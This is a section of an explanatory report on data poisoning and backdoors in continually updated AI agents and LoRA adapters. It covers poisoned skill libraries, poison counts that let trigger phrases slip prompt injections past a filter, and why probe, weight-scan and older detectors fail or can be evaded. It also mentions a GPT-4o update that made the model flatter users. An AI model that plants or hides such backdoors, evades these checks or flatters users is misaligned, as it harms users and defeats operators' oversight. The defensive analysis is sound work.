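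The main advantage of a skill is that people can read it, but writing it can hide what was wrong with the trace. In *SkillJack* (2026), Ying, Wu and colleagues had a language model judge 65 poisoned traces and the skills that two systems extracted from them. For SkillX, the judge flagged 98.5% of the traces but only 11.4% of the skills. That comparison may exaggerate the problem, because SkillX wrote about four skills per trace and some of them may have been harmless. The other system, Anything2Skill, wrote about one skill for each trace it used, and the judge flagged all of the traces but only 44.4% of the skills.

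A developer can save every version of a skill, compare it with the previous one and delete it without retraining. But deleting the poisoned trace isn't enough. Ying and colleagues found that 80.0% of attacks through skills still worked after the original records were gone.

Deleting the poisoned skill may not be enough either. In *EVOMAL* (2026), Wu, Shi and colleagues planted eight malicious skills in a library with 232 harmless ones. Coding agents used the planted skills as templates when writing new ones and copied the malicious code on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, depending on the model. After the researchers removed the planted skills, three of the six models kept spreading the code through their own copies. The worst of these still produced a new malicious skill on 68% of tasks in the fifth round. A fixed warning in the agent's instructions reduced copying to at most 6.7%.

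Skills also take effect sooner, because an agent can use a new skill in its next task, while even Cursor's fast updates to Composer take hours. In a system that shares skills, one user's poisoned traces can affect other people's agents almost immediately. If each user has separate skills, the damage normally stays within one account. To clean up a shared library, a developer needs to know which traces and older skills each skill came from. Without that record, the safest option is to restore a version of the whole library from before the attack and lose everything the agents have learned since.

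## Which defences update pipelines have and lack

A developer can act against poisoning at six points in an update: when admitting data, screening it, training on it, testing the new version, monitoring it in use, and rolling it back. Even small teams have the resources for most measures that don't depend on recognising poison, such as keeping records, restricting what an agent may do and saving old versions. But they lack a reliable way to find a backdoor. Large companies probably do too, because detectors that do well in one experiment tend to fail when the model, the trigger or the training settings change.

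### Admitting data

A provenance record lists where each training example came from, who changed it and which updates used it. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends an append-only database for this record, so that nobody can quietly rewrite an old entry. It also recommends that anyone who changes a dataset cryptographically sign the new version, and it recommends hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters it.

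Hashes can stop one cheap attack on large public datasets. Some of these datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its content. The NSA estimates that controlling enough of a dataset to poison it this way costs roughly $1,000, and as little as $60 in some cases. If the publisher has provided hashes, the replaced files won't match them. But a hash can't show that the original file was harmless. Similarly, a signature on a malicious contractor's traces proves only who supplied them, which is most useful later, when the developer needs to find everything else that contractor supplied.

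Developers can also limit how many examples each person contributes. The limit should be a fixed number rather than a percentage, because the success of most backdoors depends on the number of poisoned examples. With a limit of 10, an attacker who needed 50 would have to control five accounts. The limit also has to apply across several updates, or an attacker could add 10 examples to each.

A limit on traces per contributor suits a service with thousands of users better than a small team. If three contractors write 1,000 traces for an app, a limit of ten each would keep only 30 of them. The small team can at least find out who its contractors are, whereas a public service has to deal with purchased accounts.

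NSA suggests accepting an item of web-crawled data only if it appears on many different sites. Chen and colleagues' gate for skills similarly required support from three users. A legitimate example from a private app may have only one source, so such rules would often reject good data.

### Screening data before training

The NSA recommends cleaning the data before every fine-tuning run, using filters and anomaly detection. But the guardrail models that Boisvert and colleagues tested missed nearly all the planted traces, so a small team would probably do better to compare each new batch with an older one it trusts and read the examples whose actions or destinations appear only in the new batch. This takes little time and doesn't require access to the model.

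An older approach looks at a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each example. Spectral signatures, a method developed for image classifiers, takes all the training examples with one label and finds the direction in which their representations vary most. It then discards the examples that lie furthest out in that direction. If the poisoned examples are a distance d from the clean ones on average, the variance in the direction that separates them is

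v + p × (1 − p) × d²

where v is the ordinary variance within each group and p the poison rate. Suppose v is 1, d is 4, and harmless differences between examples produce a variance of 2 in another direction. At a poison rate of 10%, the poison's direction has a variance of 2.44 and stands out. At 1%, it has a variance of only 1.16, so the method picks the harmless direction and discards the wrong examples.

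*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes the same weakness in data cleaning generally. Cleaning works better when poison makes up a relatively large share of the data, and worse against stealthy attacks. The taxonomy also cites a study of malware classifiers in which spectral signatures failed against poison with correct labels. Agents' training data is harder still to clean because agents produce text and commands, so a developer has no obvious labels to group the examples by.

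Frequent updates leave less time for these defences. OpenClaw-RL, the prototype that trains a personal agent during use, updates after every 16 samples. A person could easily read one batch of 16 samples, but couldn't keep reading every batch all day.

### Limiting what poison can do during training

One NSA suggestion is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" the poisoned examples. This may help against false facts, which are the subject of that part of the guidance, but it is poor advice against backdoors. Extra clean data often barely weakens a backdoor and can even strengthen it.

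Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the trained model, usually by capping each example's gradient and adding random noise. In its simplest form, one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. But k examples can multiply it by up to e^(kε). If ε is 0.1, one poisoned example can raise the probability of a bad outcome by at most about 10%, but 50 can multiply it by up to 148. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the method can also make a model less accurate.

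#### Voting among separately trained models

Partition-and-vote methods come with a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate. The developer divides the training data into separate groups using a fixed rule, trains one model on each group, and takes the answer most models give. A poisoned example belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one model's vote.

Suppose 50 models vote 32 to 18 for an answer. Each changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the loser. After six changes, the original answer still wins 26 to 24. A seventh produces a tie, so the certificate covers seven poisoned examples if the tie-breaking rule favours the original answer, and six otherwise. Most of the fine-tuning attacks above used between 50 and 1,000 poisoned examples.

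It would take at least 101 models to tolerate 50 poisoned examples, even if all the models agreed. Each model also trains on less data as the number of groups rises. Splitting 1,000 examples into 50 groups leaves only 20 for each model, which is probably too few to learn most apps.

The certificate assumes that a single poisoned example is enough to control a model. Real backdoors usually need many more, so splitting 50 poisoned examples among 50 models might defeat an attack that the certificate doesn't cover. A developer could also put all of a contributor's examples in the same group, so that the same vote would tolerate six dishonest contributors, no matter how many examples each supplied. Both ideas would need testing on agents.

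Voting works best when there are only a few possible answers, but 50 agents might choose 50 reasonable next steps. Running all of them for every action would also take a lot of compute. The method assumes a clean starting model, because all 50 copies would inherit any backdoor in it. A small team could easily store 50 adapters but probably wouldn't have enough data to train them well.

### A study of poisoned LoRA adapters

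Most developers test a new version before release on ordinary tasks, which are unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a May 2026 study by Travis Lelle, tested two ways to look for the backdoor itself: trying many possible triggers and scanning the adapter's weights.

The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels prompts as harmless or as prompt injections. The clean training set had 546 examples. Lelle copied some of the injections, put a trigger phrase in front of each copy and labelled the copies harmless. Anyone who knew the phrase could then get an injection past the filter. In Lelle's scenario the attacker publishes the adapter. But the attack changed only the training data, so the results also apply to a contractor who supplies examples.

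Lelle trained three adapters at each of these poison counts:

| Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Average attack success | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.7% | 31% | 9 points |
| 18 | 3.2% | 46% | 14 points |
| 20 | 3.5% | 73% | 17 points |
| 22 | 3.9% | 69% | 22 points |
| 23 | 4.0% | 92% | 2 points |
| 24 | 4.2% | 94% | 6 points |

In single runs, 10 or fewer poisoned examples had no effect, and 25 gave 100% attack success. (The paper gives the poisoning rate for 25 examples as 4.2%, but 25 out of 571 is 4.4%.) Training made between five and six passes over the data, which may be one reason the attack needed fewer poisoned examples than in some of the one-pass experiments.

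Lelle attributes the variation between runs to the choice of examples, since some injections may carry the backdoor better than others. However, the random seed that chose those examples also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, needed less poison. Three poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the set, gave an average success rate of 6%. With five, the three runs ranged from 3% to 58% and averaged 26%. Seven examples gave 66%, and 15, which a contractor could write in an afternoon, gave 96%.

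The poisoned adapters performed normally on ordinary inputs. On the smaller model, their average accuracy was between 94.5% and 96.8%, compared with 95.7% for a clean adapter.

Lowering the adapter rank did weaken the attack. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 53% of the time on average at rank 8, but 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on clean inputs was about the same at all three ranks, so using the lowest rank that learns the task is a precaution with little downside. However, Lelle tried only one poison count at rank 8, and a few more poisoned examples might have raised the success rate to 100% there too.

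#### Probing the adapter's behaviour

The behavioural detector puts about 20 different phrases, called probes, in front of known injections and measures how often each one makes the adapter label them harmless. It then computes two scores:

gap = highest rate for any probe − average rate over all probes

mean = average rate over all probes

A large gap suggests that one phrase has an unusual effect. A high mean suggests that the backdoor responds to many phrases.

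The detector worked well when the list contained phrases similar to the trigger. Lelle's trigger cited an internet standard. When the list omitted the trigger but included five similar citations, each score separated all 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones. When the similar citations were removed too, the gap detected 25 of the 30 and the mean detected 26, still with no false alarms. The missed adapters all had weak backdoors, created with 15 to 19 poisoned examples. The same thresholds worked on small sets of adapters for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Llama model.

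A second trigger, made of common English words, was much harder to find. When the list contained nothing similar to it, the gap was 0.029 for a clean adapter and between 0.019 and 0.031 for three poisoned ones, so the gap could not distinguish poisoned adapters from the clean one. The mean flagged two of the three poisoned adapters, and the third was right at the threshold.

It is also hard to predict which phrases count as similar. The Qwen adapters responded to almost any citation from the same series of standards, but rarely to equally formal citations from other organisations. The Llama adapters, trained on the same data, responded mainly to the phrase's ordinary first word. A developer would have to cover both possibilities without knowing the phrase.

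The absence of false alarms is weak evidence because only four clean adapters were tested. Even if the true false-positive rate were 50%, all four would pass about 6% of the time. The threshold for the gap was 0.025, so two changed answers out of 60 on a single probe could set off an alarm. In the experiment with the second trigger, which used a longer list of probes, a clean adapter scored 0.031 and would have set off a false alarm.

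A filter with two labels is easier to test than an agent, because the tester knows that a backdoor must turn "injection" into "harmless". A backdoored agent might delete a file, send an email or change a payment, and the tester has to look for all of these as well as guess the trigger. Still, a small team could run a set of probes in minutes after each update, without access to the weights, though the probes would be more likely to catch a careless attacker than a careful one.

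#### Scanning the weights

Lelle's weight scan scores an adapter from its weights, without running the model. For each of the 196 matrices that the adapter changes, the scan computes the root-mean-square size of the entries in BA, the correction the adapter adds. The score is the standard deviation of those 196 sizes. On the smaller Qwen model, each scan took less than a second on an ordinary processor, and every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one. But the lowest poisoned score was only about 1% above the highest clean one.

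The scan may detect unusual training data instead of backdoors. Adapters trained with three and five poisoned examples also scored above all the clean ones, even though their backdoors never worked. Flagging them is reasonable if the aim is to find tampering. But honest labelling mistakes might raise the score in the same way, which Lelle didn't test.

The scan did not carry over to other models. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one only 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The starting weights affected the score more than the poison did. On Llama, the poisoned adapter scored higher 55.6% of the time.

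Four other statistics did separate three poisoned Llama adapters from three clean ones. With groups that small, a statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all the poisoned adapters higher 1 time in 20 by chance, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from.

The threshold set for rank 16 also failed at other ranks, flagging nothing at rank 8 and every adapter, clean or poisoned, at rank 32. A team that trains its own adapters could deal with this by comparing each update with several clean adapters, trained with the same model and settings on data the team wrote itself, but someone who downloads a single adapter usually can't.

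*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) proposes a different scan, which examines changes to four matrices in one layer's attention block, which combines information from different tokens. In Lelle's adapters, most of the change was in the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. When Lelle replaced the output of one feed-forward matrix in four adjacent layers with a clean adapter's, attack success fell from 73% to 3%. The same replacement in one of the attention matrices never brought it below 47%. The comparison used only one poisoned adapter, but it suggests that a scan limited to attention could miss some evidence of a backdoor.

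The February scan also relies on the attacker not trying to evade it. An attacker who publishes an adapter could run the scan first and keep adjusting the adapter until it passes. This would be harder for a contractor who supplies only data and never sees the weights.

#### Older detectors and repairs

Lelle also tried two older detectors on three clean adapters and three trained with 15 poisoned examples. A simplified version of Neural Cleanse, which searches for an input pattern that changes the model's answers, separated the two groups perfectly. STRIP adds unrelated text to an input and flags a trigger if the answer stays unusually steady. In this test, every clean adapter gave steadier answers than every poisoned one, so a developer following STRIP's published rule would have approved the poisoned adapters and rejected the clean ones.

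There may be no general test for backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that no one can distinguish backdoors from natural features of the data without assuming something about the attack. For example, a payment agent might legitimately learn to use a different account whenever an invoice contains a certain code. Whether that is a backdoor depends on what the company wanted, which no one can determine from the weights.

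The classic repair for a suspected backdoor is fine-pruning. The developer runs the model on clean inputs, removes the neurons that are rarely active, and fine-tunes what remains on clean data, because the backdoor probably uses neurons that ordinary tasks don't need. Fine-pruning requires access to the weights and a trusted clean dataset. A repair of this kind barely weakened AgentRAE, the backdoor in phone agents. An attacker can also evade fine-pruning by using neurons that ordinary tasks need, as Guo and colleagues did. Clean training without pruning is easier for a small team, but it isn't reliable either.

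### Watching the agent in use

When triggered inputs are rare, a detector that checks every input can catch nearly all of them and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs contain the trigger, and the detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. It then flags 99 triggered inputs and 990 harmless ones, so about 91% of its flags are false alarms.

| | Triggered | Harmless | Total |
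|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Alarms | 99 | 990 | 1,089 |

Only 99 of the 1,089 alarms (9%) are correct, and reviewing them all at two minutes each would take about 36 hours. If only 10 inputs contained the trigger, about 1% of the alarms would be correct. In the original example, reducing the false-positive rate to 1% would help far more than catching the one triggered input that was missed, because it would leave 198 alarms, half of them correct.

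These figures matter less if an alarm only makes the agent ask the user for confirmation. But users who get a needless request in one of every ten tasks will probably start approving requests without reading them.

The NSA suggests monitoring a model's accuracy. It says a slow decline probably means that the world has changed, while an abrupt one more likely means an attack. This rule fits poison that damages a model's overall performance. But a backdoor may not change average accuracy, and an attacker who adds a little poison to every update could cause a slow decline. Sudden changes can also happen without an attacker, as when a ChatGPT update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

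Restricting what an agent can do can limit the harm from poisoning even when nobody detects it. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating a model as an untrusted part of the system and designing the application so that a bad output does little harm. For example, a shopping agent could be blocked from contacting any server except the shop's and the courier's, and required to get the customer's approval for a new delivery address. A small team can set up such rules once and keep them through every update. The rules won't stop an agent from misusing an action it is allowed to take, such as ordering the wrong product.

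### Rolling back

Rolling back to an earlier version of the model requires saved weights and a reason to think that version was clean. Saving the weights is easy with adapters. A hundred versions of an adapter the size of Apple's, which is 160 megabytes, take up 16 gigabytes.

Choosing the right version to restore can be much harder. If a company released a new model every five hours and found a backdoor 30 days after the poison arrived, it would have 144 suspect versions. OpenAI didn't have this problem with GPT-4o because it knew which update had caused the flattery.

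Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces a known attack back to the training examples responsible. A small team could try a crude version by retraining without half of its contributors and checking whether the backdoor disappears. Repeating this on the suspicious half would identify one malicious contributor among 64 in six rounds. The team would need an input that triggers the backdoor, the old training data, and a record of who supplied each example. Some contracts forbid keeping user data long enough for this, and results could be misleading when the amount of poison is close to the minimum needed to create the backdoor.

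After finding the source, the developer also has to remove its examples from any replay store, or the next update could reintroduce the backdoor. A team with a small adapter can more simply train every new version from the original base model instead of continuing from the last adapter. Poison then affects a new version only if it is still in the training set. Cursor couldn't easily do this with Composer, because the company keeps adjusting all the weights of a very large model and its records soon become outdated.

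### Checks by fine-tuning services

Companies that let others fine-tune their models have left much of the checking to the customer. Apple suggested tests to developers who trained its adapters, but those tests would not have revealed a backdoor unless they happened to include the trigger.

Souly and colleagues and Tan and colleagues submitted poisoned datasets, some containing harmful requests, to OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which trained GPT-3.5-turbo on them. Any checks the service made did not prevent the backdoors. The model is old, so this is weak evidence about OpenAI's current checks. Customers of a service like this don't receive the weights, so they can't scan them or fine-prune the model and can only test its behaviour.

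### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has binding rules on poisoning, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification and the safety components of certain products. Most shopping, phone and coding agents are probably outside that class. The European Commission's *Article 15*, an online copy of the relevant article, sets out two duties.

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, describes these feedback loops as cycles in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. An agent trained on its own traces could develop such a loop without any attacker, so this duty doesn't deal with poisoning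 directly.

The other duty is to make high-risk systems resilient to attempts by outsiders to change how the systems behave. The measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and poisoned pre-trained components. The article doesn't name a test or set an acceptable attack success rate. A developer could presumably meet this duty with good records and restricted actions, but what counts as appropriate will depend on technical standards and the authorities.

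Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the rules. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by safety laws. Systems released before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If regulators don't treat routine retraining as a significant change, an agent released in 2027 could learn from new data for years without coming under Article 15.

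According to the Act's introductory text (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), monitoring after release is "key" to dealing promptly with risks from systems that keep learning. This text explains the law's purpose but doesn't create duties by itself.

### What official guidance recommends

NIST's taxonomy is voluntary and explicitly sets no legal standard. Vassilev and colleagues list defences and their weaknesses, but they don't prescribe a set for every developer or say how much risk is acceptable. They call protection against poisoned third-party models a critical open problem.

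The guidance from NSA and its partners also contains only recommendations, aimed mainly at government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It is more specific about updates than the EU's law. It says developers need to verify and validate a system each time they add new data or user feedback, and should protect that feedback as carefully as the original training data. For a model like Cursor Tab, which gets a new version every two hours or so, nearly all this checking would have to be automatic.

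Buyers should also strongly consider asking suppliers of data and models to certify that their products are free from known compromised data. A supplier could honestly certify this without having looked for unknown backdoors. The advice that may be hardest for a small team to accept is that an organisation without the resources to check web-crawled data shouldn't use it until there is a dependable way to establish which sources to trust.
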